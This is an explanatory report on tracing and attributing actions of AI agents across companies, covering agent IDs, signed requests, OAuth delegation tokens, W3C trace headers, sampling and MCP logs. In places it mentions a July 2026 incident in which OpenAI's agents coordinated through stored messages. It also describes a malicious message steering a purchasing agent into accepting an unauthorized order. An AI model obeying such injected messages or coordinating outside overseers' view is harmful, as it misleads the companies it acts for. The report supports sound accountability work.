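The injured party often learns of the harm first and has the strongest reason to move quickly. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and collected a large log before OpenAI got in touch. But an injured company can only ask others for their records, and they may see the request as preparation for a lawsuit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery among the unresolved questions, and that uncertainty gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise silence.

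The agent's operator usually has the prompts and tool calls, and it can stop the agent. But it also has a stake in the findings, and it may not know that its agent was involved. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to realize this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. An outside team can receive confidential records from companies that would not show them to each other, but it depends on those companies for access, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If the team spends the first month negotiating terms, logs kept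 for only 30 days may be deleted before it starts. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

The best arrangement is probably to change who leads the inquiry partway through. The injured party should send the preservation requests on the first day, since it needs nobody's permission. An outside team should take over investigating the cause if the companies disagree or an operator's conduct is in doubt. In the constructed example, neither company is disinterested, because the retailer is the injured party and runs one of the agents, and the supplier runs the other. Their standing agreement could name an outside investigator in advance.

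## Identifying the agent that acted and who answers for it

Suppose the retailer was running 40 copies of its purchasing agent on the day one of them revised the standing order. The account name in the supplier's log alone would not show which copy made the revision or whether an employee had authorized it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had no agent identifier to compare, so they had to match traces the attack had left.

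### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance of an AI system its own ID, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft. If a user regenerates an answer in a chat session and continues from there, the new branch counts as a separate instance and gets a new ID linked to the old one.

An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information attached to it. The identifier could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with these attributes: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

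The company that runs the system for its users issues the ID, because it can usually see when a session begins. In the constructed example, that company would probably be the retailer. The company that hosts the model receives requests through the router and may not know which of them come from the same agent. Chan and colleagues leave such chains of companies to future work.

Whoever receives an ID also has to check that it is genuine. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or copy a real one onto another agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and the issuer's digital signature exposes forgery. To prevent copying, the issuer has to bind the ID to the output it accompanies.

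Chan and colleagues illustrate an investigation with scam phone calls. A user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and each gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that issued them, with a warrant for their logs if necessary. The links between IDs lead from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time, since the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway. The time saved matters a good deal when logs expire after 30 days.

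The links are easy to evade. A user can paste the contents of one session into another, or combine two hosted instances in their own program, without the hosting companies noticing. People who run their own agents can leave out the ID. The telephone service could require one, but Chan and colleagues generally want services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests those agents can make. They also warn investigators against treating an ID as conclusive.

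### Signed requests, certificates and descriptions

Several technologies could supply parts of such an ID. Most rely on pairs of cryptographic keys. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Much of the new work consists of drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone updates it, and anyone can submit one, so a draft that a working group has adopted carries more weight than one person's submission.

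*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how a bot can sign its web requests. The bot's provider publishes public keys at a web address and signs each request with a private key. The signature must cover that address, the receiving site's name, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The site fetches the public keys and checks the signature.

Meunier and Major's method is described in an IETF working group draft dated September 1, 2026, but some companies already use it. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel check signatures for the sites they serve.

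A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but not who operates the bot or whether anyone authorized the request. The signature also does not have to cover the request body, which would normally contain the order quantity. If the purchasing agent signed only the required parts, the supplier could later attach the agent's valid signature to a request for 9,000 units and claim to have received it that way. The agent can prevent this by signing a hash of the body, which the draft allows but does not require.

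Investigators should save the provider's published keys on the first day. Providers replace their keys from time to time, and nobody can check an old signature without the matching public key.

Companies often use workload certificates to identify their programs. SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for issuing them, gives each program a name made up of the organization's domain and a path. The organization's identity system checks where and how the program is running, then signs a short-lived certificate that ties the name to a key. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for agents. It rejects fixed API keys, which are secret strings that work for anyone who has them and don't identify who is using them. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

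When an agent connects directly to a tool, each can check the other's certificate. Many companies put a proxy or gateway in between, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the tool. The tool's log may then contain the proxy's identity instead of the agent's.

Signed agent descriptions are at an earlier stage. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) builds on AGTP, a proposed protocol for agent traffic. Every agent starts with a document that names the person or organization accountable for it. The platform that registers the agent signs this document, and the document's SHA-256 hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier. The agent sends this identifier and its owner's identifier with every request.

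In Hood's design, signed records also link each action to the request that prompted it and the decision that permitted it. Each record includes the hash of the same agent's previous record, so altering or removing a record from the middle of the chain leaves a detectable break. The design is one person's proposal, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on November 22.

NIST is still planning its work on agent identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. They want organizations to be able to link an agent's actions to both the agent and a particular user. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's first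 phase covers only agents inside an enterprise. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which an injured outsider would have most trouble identifying.

### Reading a delegation token

Signed requests and certificates identify software, but the purchasing agent also acts on someone's behalf. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask users to let one application access another, handles this with tokens, which are pieces of data that a program presents to show what it may do.

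*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token names only the retailer's employee, so the supplier cannot tell the agent's orders from ones the employee placed personally. Under delegation, the token names both the employee and the agent.

Suppose the supplier already lets the retailer's staff log in to its ordering site through the retailer's own login system. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a working-group draft, describes how an application could use that trust. The purchasing agent gives the retailer's login system proof that the employee has logged in, and gets a signed grant in return. It takes the grant to the supplier's authorization server, which issues a token for dealing with the sales agent.

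The invented token below also follows McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a one-author draft that would standardize how tokens describe the acting agent. Anyone who holds a token of this type can decode its fields unless the issuer has encrypted it.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | supplier-auth | The supplier's authorization server issued the token |
| `aud` | sales-agent | The token is for use with the supplier's sales agent |
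| `sub` | employee-4821 | The retailer's employee, whose authority the agent is using |
| `act.sub` | purchasing-agent/7f3a | The instance of the purchasing agent making the request |
| `act.iss` | retailer-agents | The retailer's naming system, in which the agent's name has its meaning |
| `act.sub_profile` | ai_agent | The acting party is an AI agent |
| `client_id` | retailer-procurement | The software registration under which the agent got the token |
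| `scope` | orders.revise | The token permits changes to orders |
| `iat`, `exp` | 1790863200, 1790863500 | The token was valid from 14:00 to 14:05 UTC on October 1, 2026 |
| `jti` | 9c41e7 | The token's own serial number |
| `cnf` | (fingerprint of a public key) | The user of the token must hold the matching private key |

The supplier's own server signed this token, so the supplier could in theory have made it up after the fact. On its own, the token is therefore weak evidence against the retailer. An investigator should also ask the supplier for the grant from the retailer's login system, which is better evidence because only the retailer could have signed it.

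The `client_id` field is easy to misread. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity there. McGuinness argues against this because one registration may cover many agents, and puts the identity in `act.sub` instead. An investigator needs to find out which convention the supplier's server followed before treating either field as the agent's identity.

The `scope` field allows the agent to revise orders but sets no limit on quantity. The token is therefore evidence that the employee let the agent change the order, but not that the employee agreed to 900 units. Any limit would be in the agent's instructions or in the companies' contract. Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which can carry the amount of a specific transaction but are mainly for passing a request between services behind a tool or agent.

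A longer chain is harder to interpret. The sales agent could exchange the token for a new one and use that to call the stock-lookup tool, instead of using the supplier's own credential. The new token would name the sales agent as the current actor, with the purchasing agent nested inside as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as background information, which a service must ignore when deciding whether to allow access. McGuinness adds that the issuer of the new token has not necessarily authenticated the earlier actors.

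*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth has no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain. The draft offers six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees. The supplier might prefer to reveal little, since a full chain would tell the warehouse company who the supplier's customer was.

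The supplier may not have kept the token. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the usual security advice to log a token's serial number or hash instead of the token itself, so that someone who steals the log cannot use the token. An investigator who finds only `9c41e7` in the sales agent's log has to ask for the authorization server's record of the token it issued under that number.

### What an identifier can establish

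An identifier might support four separate claims: which key someone used, which instance held the key, which operator runs the instance, and who authorized the act. The mechanisms differ in how many of these they support.

| Mechanism | Key | Instance | Operator | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID proposed by Chan and colleagues | The issuer's key, if the issuer signs the ID | Yes | The company that issued the ID | Only through that company's logs |
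| Signed web request | Yes | Only if each instance has its own key | Whoever controls the web address, possibly a platform | No |
| Workload certificate | Yes | Only if each instance has its own name or key | The organization that controls the domain | No |
| Delegation token | Only with a `cnf` field | Only if the agent's name is unique to the instance | Through the naming system in `act.iss` | Names the user and the general permission |
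| AGTP record | Yes | Not from the permanent identifier alone | Names an accountable owner | Refers to a recorded decision |

If all 40 purchasing agents sign with one key, a signature identifies the retailer but not the agent that acted. The investigator then depends on the internal logs of the retailer, which is a party to the dispute. If a platform signs for all its customers' agents, the signature may identify only the platform. Meunier and Major advise using separate keys for agents that a provider wants to tell apart.

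A stolen credential can make an innocent agent instance look responsible. The blog post *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* notes that the actor's name in a token is just a string, so a thief who reuses a stolen token looks like the agent it names. The `cnf` field stops a thief who has the token but not the private key. If the thief has both, a forged request may look exactly like a real one.

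The retailer can remove a stolen key from its published list, but other companies may accept the key until their saved copies of the list expire. In one example from Meunier and Major, a copy lasts 24 hours. For requests made between the theft and that expiry, investigators need independent evidence, such as network addresses or the agent's own record of what it sent.

An attacker can also misuse an agent without stealing its credentials. Kasselman and colleagues bar the language model from seeing the credentials, so a malicious message cannot make the model reveal them. But the program around the model could still use them for any action the model chose. If a malicious message from the supplier had led the purchasing agent to accept 900 units, the key, instance and operator would all be genuine, and only the authorization would be in doubt.

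A human approval may not establish who answers for the agent's action. Kasselman and colleagues count a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as authorization only if the authorization server issues a grant for it. Without that grant, the retailer's own log may be the only evidence that the employee agreed.

Copying an agent can produce two instances with the same identifier. An engineer who clones a server may also clone the agent's private key and memory, and both copies can then sign as the original. Hood's chain of records could expose this, because both copies would continue from the same last record, and anyone comparing their records would find two successors to that record. But a company that had dealt with only one copy would see nothing wrong.

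An investigator may trace a valid identifier to an agent instance that no longer exists, because an instance may run for only five minutes and its certificate may expire within the hour. The operator's issuance log, which connects each certificate or token to a machine, software version and task, may then be the only way to find out what the identifier referred to. Preservation requests should name this log. Even a complete log may not show which model the instance was using.

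### The surveillance objection

An identifier that reliably leads investigators to a person can also help companies and governments track that person, an objection Chan and colleagues raise to their own proposal. If a personal assistant shopped, booked travel and wrote messages under one ID, every service it used would see that ID. The services could combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies, and learn a lot about the assistant's user.

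They could then use what they learned to influence the assistant or to rank users and unfairly refuse some of them. The company that issued the ID would also have a database linking IDs to accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Hood's design goes further by sending the owner's identifier with every request, and that identifier can be a national identity number where the law permits.

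One reply is to require IDs only where the possible harm is large. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large payments and for services that let an agent contact people. Most everyday browsing would then not require an ID, although services that find IDs useful may start requiring them more widely.

Another option is to identify organizations instead of people. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or role, never a particular person. This works well for the retailer, whose suppliers mainly need to know which company they are dealing with. It works less well for people who run agents at home, because a key that only one person uses identifies that person, whatever its label.

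Pseudonyms are the most promising reply for personal agents. The operator gives each instance a random identifier, keeps its link to the user's account private, and reveals that link only after an incident. The scam-call example comes close to this, since the police may need a warrant to see the companies' logs. Jones and colleagues also allow a token to represent its user by a pseudonym. An operator could also use a different pseudonym with each service, so that services could not combine their records. Two victims of the same agent would then have to go through the operator to discover that they had dealt with the same one, because their identifiers would not match.

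Victims also have to trust the operator to reveal the right user. A hash can make it harder for the operator to change its records after an incident. Before an instance starts, the operator writes an entry containing the account, agent version, start time and a long random number that prevents others from guessing the contents. The hash of the whole entry becomes the instance's identifier. After an incident, the operator reveals the entry, and the investigator hashes it and compares the result with the identifier. A match shows that the operator wrote the entry before the agent used the identifier, though the operator could have written something false. If the operator has deleted the entry, the investigator can't use the identifier to find the account.

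The operator could also encrypt its entries so that opening one requires both its own key and a key held by an outside body, such as an arbitrator. This would protect users from a thief who broke into the operator's systems or an employee curious about a customer, but not from a government that could compel both keyholders.

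## Following one request across company boundaries

An agent identifier can show which instance made a request, but investigators also need to know what other companies' systems did as a result. They usually find this out through distributed tracing, which relies on each company recording the trace's shared identifier and passing it on.

### X-Trace and Dapper

*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) describes a system for tracing requests that pass through several organizations. It gives the example of a Wikipedia user who edits a page, reloads it and sees the old version. In 2006 Wikipedia had 33 web caches and other layers of caching, so many machines could have returned the old page. Even with logs, administrators had no common way to tell which logs to examine or how to match their entries.

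X-Trace puts a task identifier in the original request, and each device copies it into any requests that result. The device also adds identifiers for its own operation and the one before it. An investigator can use these identifiers to arrange the operations in a tree.

Each organization keeps its own reports of what its devices did. If a user asks for them, the organization can send a web address and decide how much detail to show once the user logs in. A retailer and a supplier could therefore file their records under the same identifier and decide later whether to share them. This is close to what an inquiry between companies needs, but it works only if the companies have adopted the system.

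Google built its tracing system, Dapper, for a single company. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) explain in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that nearly all of Google's programs communicated through the same software, so Google could cover almost everything it ran by adding tracing there. Each span, or unit of work, in a Dapper trace records its own ID, its parent's ID and a trace ID shared by all the spans. A span with no parent is the root of the trace.

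### The trace headers

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web, sets a common format for passing these IDs between different companies' tracing tools. They travel in HTTP headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its offer in round 14 with this invented header:

`traceparent: 00-5c1e0f7a92b84d3e8a6607bd41f29c3a-7d20b6e19f4c8a35-01`

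| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `5c1e0f7a92b84d3e8a6607bd41f29c3a` | The whole trace; stays the same from one company to the next |
| Parent ID | `7d20b6e19f4c8a35` | The sender's current span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's first span |
| Flags | `01` | The last bit is the sampled flag; 1 means that the sender may have recorded this request |

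Some older systems keep only the last 16 characters of the trace ID, so investigators should search for those as well. The IDs are normally random numbers, and W3C forbids putting personal information in them. They show which records belong together but not who made the request.

A second header, `tracestate`, holds a list of entries from the tracing tools that handled the request, with the newest on the left. In W3C's example, a request goes from a system that uses a tool called Congo to one that uses Rojo:

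`tracestate: rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE`

This gives investigators the request's rough route, but each tool keeps only its latest entry. If the request returned to Congo, the new entry would replace Congo's earlier one.

A separate header called `baggage` carries any values the application's developers choose, such as `order=48213`. If every company received the order number, investigators could easily use it to match records across companies. But W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) advises developers to keep confidential information out of baggage, or to keep baggage out of requests that cross a trust boundary. Companies that follow this advice may remove the most useful header from requests to other companies, where an investigator needs it. The baggage format was still a candidate standard in August 2025, when W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group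 Charter* (2025) gave mid-2026 as the expected completion date.

### One round through four companies

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a new trace for each round, and all four companies keep their records of round 14. The main records might look like this:

| Company | Operation | Span | Parent | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Handle round 14 | r1 | None | A |
| Retailer | Ask the model what to offer | r2 | r1 | A |
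| Model router | Choose a host and pass on the prompt | m1 | r2 | A |
| Retailer | Send the offer to the sales agent | r3 | r1 | A |
| Supplier | Answer the offer | s1 | None, but linked to r3 | B |
| Supplier | Call the stock-lookup tool | s2 | s1 | B |
| Warehouse company | Look up the stock | No span | None | None |

The router keeps the retailer's trace ID, so the trace continues there. The supplier's server gives every outside request a new trace ID, which starts a second trace. The warehouse company's server ignores trace headers and records no trace data, only an ordinary log entry. An investigator with all these records would have two trees, rooted at r1 and s1, and a log entry that belongs to neither.

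A trace can look complete even when a company is missing from it. Suppose the retailer's prompts reached the router through another company's gateway. If the gateway put its own span ID in the header and later deleted the span, the router's span would have a parent ID that matched no span, and the investigator would know to look for the missing one. But the W3C standard also lets a service pass the header on unchanged. The router's span would then have the retailer's span, r2, as its parent, and nothing in the tree would show that the gateway was involved.

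Investigators can also read too much into a gap. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a lost report can look like a failed operation.

### Why a company may restart a trace

W3C lets companies restart a trace with a new ID, mainly to protect privacy. Suppose the retailer asks two suppliers for offers under one trace ID, and both check stock with the same warehouse company. If the suppliers passed the ID on, the warehouse company could work out that they were competing for the same order.

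W3C calls such concerns "theoretical rather than practical" and asks companies to keep restarts to a minimum. In a February 2020 privacy review, Doty singled out that sentence and objected that the standard sometimes played down risks and discouraged remedies. W3C kept the sentence, but the case of the two suppliers suggests that the objection had merit.

An entry in the `tracestate` header may also show which version of a monitoring tool the sender uses. IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft standard for managing network equipment, warns that outsiders could use trace headers to infer a map of the network.

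Accepting trace headers from outside is also risky. An attacker could set the sampled flag on every request to overload a company's tracing system or run up its bill, or reuse one trace ID for many requests so that unrelated records appear to belong together. Because nothing in the header is signed, a matching trace ID is only a lead that investigators should confirm with other evidence. For services that only the public calls, Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* describes ignoring all incoming trace headers as the easiest solution.

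A system can start a new trace without losing the connection to the incoming one. The developer mhlidd (2025) gave a tracing library from the monitoring company Datadog three ways to handle an incoming trace. "Continue", the default, keeps the incoming trace ID. "Restart" creates a new ID but adds a span link, a reference from the new span to the old trace. "Ignore" creates a new trace without the link.

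The supplier's span s1 contains the ID of trace A, but the retailer's records contain no reference to trace B. To find trace B, the retailer has to give the supplier the ID of trace A and ask it to search its span links, because a search by trace ID would find nothing. W3C's charter includes plans for responses to carry trace information too, which could let the supplier send back the ID of trace B.

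### What sampling leaves behind

Companies often record only a sample of their traces to save money and avoid slowing their systems. When Google tested Dapper on a web search cluster, tracing every request increased the average response time by 16.3 percent, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this small a sample is enough for most analyses of busy services, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. This is reasonable for engineers looking for slow servers, but an incident investigator may need the trace of one particular request.

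Suppose all four companies use tracing and each keeps 10 percent of traces. If they choose independently, the chance that all four keep the same request is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they share one decision, the chance is one in 10. Independent choices leave at least one record of more requests, about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴), but only about 5 percent of requests leave records at two or more companies that an investigator could compare.

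If each of the negotiation's 14 rounds has its own trace and the companies share one decision about whether to keep each trace, the chance of keeping a complete record of at least one round is 77 percent. If each company decides independently, the chance is about 0.14 percent. Even with shared decisions, the chance of keeping complete records of all 14 rounds is one in 100 trillion. If the retailer put the whole negotiation in one trace, that chance would be one in 10.

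Companies can share a decision about which traces to keep by following the sampled flag they receive, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, and a busy or cautious service may ignore it. Dapper instead converts each trace ID into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below a threshold. Companies that used the same formula and threshold would keep the same traces without consulting each other.

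This works well only if the trace IDs are random. According to Sundaram, the next version of W3C's standard adds a flag showing that at least the last seven bytes of an ID are random. Restarting a trace also interferes, because the new ID produces a new decision. If the supplier restarted the trace and the warehouse company followed the supplier's new ID, one request in 100 would remain complete.

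Some companies decide whether to keep a request's trace only after seeing how the request turned out. This can preserve traces of errors and unusually slow requests, but the growing order might have involved neither, so its trace might not have been kept.

Operators would do better to trace every request through which an agent can place an order, spend money or change another company's data. Sigelman and colleagues say that low-volume services can trace every request with acceptable overhead. Their tracing system, Dapper, took about 200 billionths of a second to create and close a root span, the first record in a trace. That delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model. Storing what the agent read and wrote is a larger burden, and tracing tools often leave that content out.

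### What agent tracing records by default

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source project for recording traces. Its conventions for generative AI give tools common names for facts such as the model requested and the number of tokens used. The table summarizes OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* as they stood in April 2026:

| Information | Recorded by default? | Status |
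|---|---|---|
| Type of operation; model provider | Yes | In development |
| Model requested; model that answered; token counts | Yes, if available | In development |
| Identifiers for the conversation, response and tool call | Yes, if available | In development |
| Type of error; server address and port | Yes, where they apply | Stable |
| System prompt; messages to and from the model | No | In development |
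| Tool arguments and results | No | In development |

With the default settings, span s2 would show when the sales agent called the stock-lookup tool, but not the stock figure it received. The retailer's spans would show that its agent called a model, but not the prompt or the answer. Investigators could therefore reconstruct the route of round 14 without learning what anyone offered.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it may be sensitive and expensive to store. If either is a concern for a system in regular use, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference in the span. The software that saves the content is supposed to run whether or not sampling keeps the span. An investigator should ask for this store even if the trace is missing, since it may still hold the prompts.

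The generative AI conventions are changing quickly. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive releases, from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools not to switch to the new names by default, so two companies may record the same fact under different names. Investigators need to search for both.

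OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which cover operations such as creating an agent, were still in development in April. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to their own repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release there as of August 21.

### Joining records without a shared trace ID

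The warehouse company's log entry has no trace ID, so an investigator has to match it to the supplier's call without one. Engineers can usually follow a task through one organization's logs using network addresses, user names and timestamps, but Fonseca and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work across organizations. An investigator looking into a single incident has a better chance than an automatic system, because a person can examine each match.

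Request numbers are usually the best substitute. The retailer and the supplier may both log the order number, and the retailer and the router may both log the identifier of each model response. But a number may be unique only within one company's system, so two suppliers could each have an order 48213. And if the purchasing agent gets no reply and resends its offer, the supplier may log two offers under one order number, and an investigator could match the supplier's answer to the wrong offer.

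Two companies can also compare hashes of their messages. An extra space or a different order of fields changes the hash, so they first need to agree on which fields to include and how to format them. A match shows that the content was the same, but not that the records describe the same event. The sales agent may have sent an identical stock query in all 14 rounds, producing 14 identical hashes.

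Timing is the least reliable way to match a request across two companies' logs. Suppose the supplier's log shows that an agent looked up a product at 14:02:10, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds either way. The investigator has to consider every matching lookup the warehouse company received in a four-second window. If the supplier's other agents together look up the same product at random moments, once every 10 seconds on average, there is a 33 percent chance that the window contains at least one unrelated lookup.

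If records are missing, the only candidate entry may still be the wrong one. Suppose the warehouse company kept a random 10 percent of its log entries. The right entry would be present in one window in 10, and each window would contain an average of 0.04 unrelated entries. Among windows with exactly one entry, the ratio of right to wrong matches would be 0.1 to 0.036 (0.9 × 0.04), so about 26 percent of these matches would be wrong.

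Checking the stock figure might not help, since two lookups of the same product a second apart would normally return the same number. A series of events is better evidence. If all 14 of the supplier's lookups match entries at the warehouse company with about the same time difference, the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The investigator's timeline should state which key joined each pair of records and how many candidates there were, so that others can recheck the weak matches.

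Even correctly matched records do not prove that one event caused another. Dapper used identifiers throughout, but its traces still sometimes showed unrelated events as causes.

### Influence that no trace carries

Trace headers travel with requests, but agents can also influence each other through stored files and messages. Suppose an instance of the sales agent writes in a shared file that this retailer accepts any increase below 20 percent. Six hours later, another instance reads the file and proposes 17 percent. The second instance's trace may show that it opened the file, but nothing connects that trace to the instance that wrote the note. OpenAI's agents coordinated through stored messages in July, and the outside researchers had to search the transcripts to find the actions that wrote those messages.

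X-Trace can follow an email that waits on a server for hours because the message contains the task identifier. Agents could similarly save their trace and span IDs with each note, so that the reader's software could add a span link. Links suit this better than parents do because an agent may draw on notes from many earlier sessions. X-Trace's tree structure cannot naturally represent several requests that merge into one.

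Without such links, an investigator needs the file's version history, showing who made each change and when, and a log of who read it. Traces that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions can list the documents an agent retrieved, but only if the operator turns that option on. If an agent later summarizes its notes and deletes the originals, a search for the original wording may find nothing.

One company's actions can also influence another company's agents through ordinary business data. When the retailer accepts a larger order, the warehouse company may reserve the units, and its tool then returns a lower stock figure to other suppliers' agents, which may change their offers in response. Those agents' traces could contain the correct figure without showing why it had changed. Only the warehouse company's record of stock movements would connect their offers to the retailer's order.

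## What Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent messages leave behind

When a trace breaks at a trust boundary, the companies on both sides can still log the messages that crossed it, which have their own identifiers. In the constructed example, the sales agent calls the stock-lookup tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the purchasing agent negotiates with the sales agent through Agent2Agent (A2A). The retailer can log the A2A messages and the warehouse company can log the MCP messages, but only the supplier sees both. Unless the supplier passes a trace ID from one protocol's messages to the other's, only its own records show which lookup belonged to which offer.

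### One stock lookup

The table lists the fields of the round 14 lookup that could serve as evidence under the MCP specification of July 28, 2026. It draws on Model Context Protocol's *Overview* and *Tools* (2026). Both companies see all of these fields and can log them.

| Field | Written by | Status | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Supplier; the server repeats it in the result | Required | Which result answers which request |
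| `name`, `arguments` | Supplier | Name required; arguments depend on the tool | The tool called and the product code |
| `protocolVersion`, `clientCapabilities` | Supplier | Required | The version and optional features the caller supported |
| `clientInfo` | Supplier | Recommended | The name and version of the calling software |
| `traceparent`, `tracestate`, `baggage` | Supplier | Optional | The trace the call belongs to |
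| Credential | Supplier | Depends on the server | The account that made the call |
| `resultType` | Warehouse company | Required | Whether the result is final or the tool needs more input |
| `content`, `structuredContent` | Warehouse company | Depends on the tool | The stock figure |
| `isError` | Warehouse company | True if the tool fails | Whether the agent received an error instead of a figure |
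| `lastModified` | Warehouse company | Optional | When the returned content last changed |
| `serverInfo` | Warehouse company | Recommended | The name and version of the server's software |

The request ID is a weak join key because it only has to differ from the IDs of the same sender's requests that are still waiting for an answer. A client that waits for each answer before sending the next request could give all 14 lookups the ID 1. Investigators therefore need to combine the ID with the credential, the product code and the time.

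If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send a new request with a new ID. The warehouse company would then log two lookups, and MCP has no field to mark the second as a repeat of the first. This matters little for a stock lookup, but if the tool places orders, an investigator could mistake one intended order for two.

The names in `clientInfo` and `serverInfo` are self-reported, and MCP does not verify them. The specification provides them for display, logging and debugging, and warns against relying on them for security decisions. They also describe software, so every instance of the supplier's sales agent would probably send the same name. A caller can omit its name, and according to the documentation for MCP's PHP SDK, a server must not refuse a request for that reason.

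MCP defines no field for the time of a request or result, so investigators have to get those times from each company's own log. But if the warehouse company filled in MCP's optional `lastModified` value, the supplier's log might show that the sales agent had based its offer on an old stock figure.

The supplier should also save the tool's definition as its agent received it. A definition includes a name, a description and the formats of the input and output, but no version number. The warehouse company could redefine `units` from "units on the shelf" to "units on the shelf or on order" without changing the tool's name. The client may also be working from a saved copy of the definition, which stays fresh for five minutes in one example in the specification.

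Human approval leaves little evidence. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but an ordinary call has no field recording that anyone approved it. A tool can request confirmation by returning a result that requires more input. The client then sends the call again with the answer attached. The tool's operator can log that answer but still has to trust the client's account of who gave it.

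The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool usage for auditing. Its security requirements for tool servers cover access controls and input checks, but not logging. The supplier, which runs the client, therefore has more reason under MCP to keep a record of the lookup than the warehouse company, which runs the server.

### What replaced the session header

Under MCP's previous version, from November 2025, a server could assign a session ID in a header called `Mcp-Session-Id`, which the client then had to include in every later request. Both companies therefore had the same ID for all the requests in a session. If the sales agent had made all 14 lookups in one session, the warehouse company could have found them with a single search.

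The July version removed sessions and their header. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any copy of a server can now handle any request without shared storage, which makes large services easier to run. But the change also makes incidents harder to investigate, because 14 lookups are now 14 separate requests. Unless the supplier adds a trace ID, the requests may share only a credential, a product code and the software's name.

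In partial compensation, a single surviving log entry now contains more information, because every request includes the protocol version and usually the client's name. Clients used to give both only once, at the start of a connection, so an investigator who lacked that first message might not have known either.

A server that needs to keep state between calls can return a *handle*, a string that the agent includes in later calls. In the specification's example, a tool creates a shopping basket and returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the agent passes that string to another tool to add an item. Handles can be good join keys because both companies have them. But MCP treats them as ordinary arguments, so an investigator has to recognize them among the other data. The language model also has to copy the handle from one call to the next and could use one from a different job. The stock-lookup tool doesn't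 need to keep state, so it would probably never issue a handle.

Investigators will encounter both versions for some time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, programs built directly with its TypeScript software kit continue to use the older protocol unless their developers opt in to the new one. The first thing to check in an MCP log is therefore the protocol version, because a log from the older version may still contain session IDs.

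### Optional traces and disappearing log messages

MCP allows but does not require the supplier to include the trace headers described earlier. They go in `_meta`, the part of the message body reserved for metadata, instead of in the HTTP headers, so a web server that logs only the headers of incoming requests would not record them.

The rules come from SEP-414, one of the proposals through which MCP's maintainers change the specification. According to Model Context Protocol, SEP-414 documents what several implementations already did. It fixes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Otherwise, one developer might have written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which another developer's tracing tool would not have recognized.

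A server can receive a trace ID without recording it. *Server Context*, part of the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, explains that the kit passes the three values through unchanged but does not depend on OpenTelemetry. The developer has to connect them to a tracing system. If the warehouse company never did this, a search of its traces for the supplier's ID would find nothing, though a copy of the full request might still contain it.

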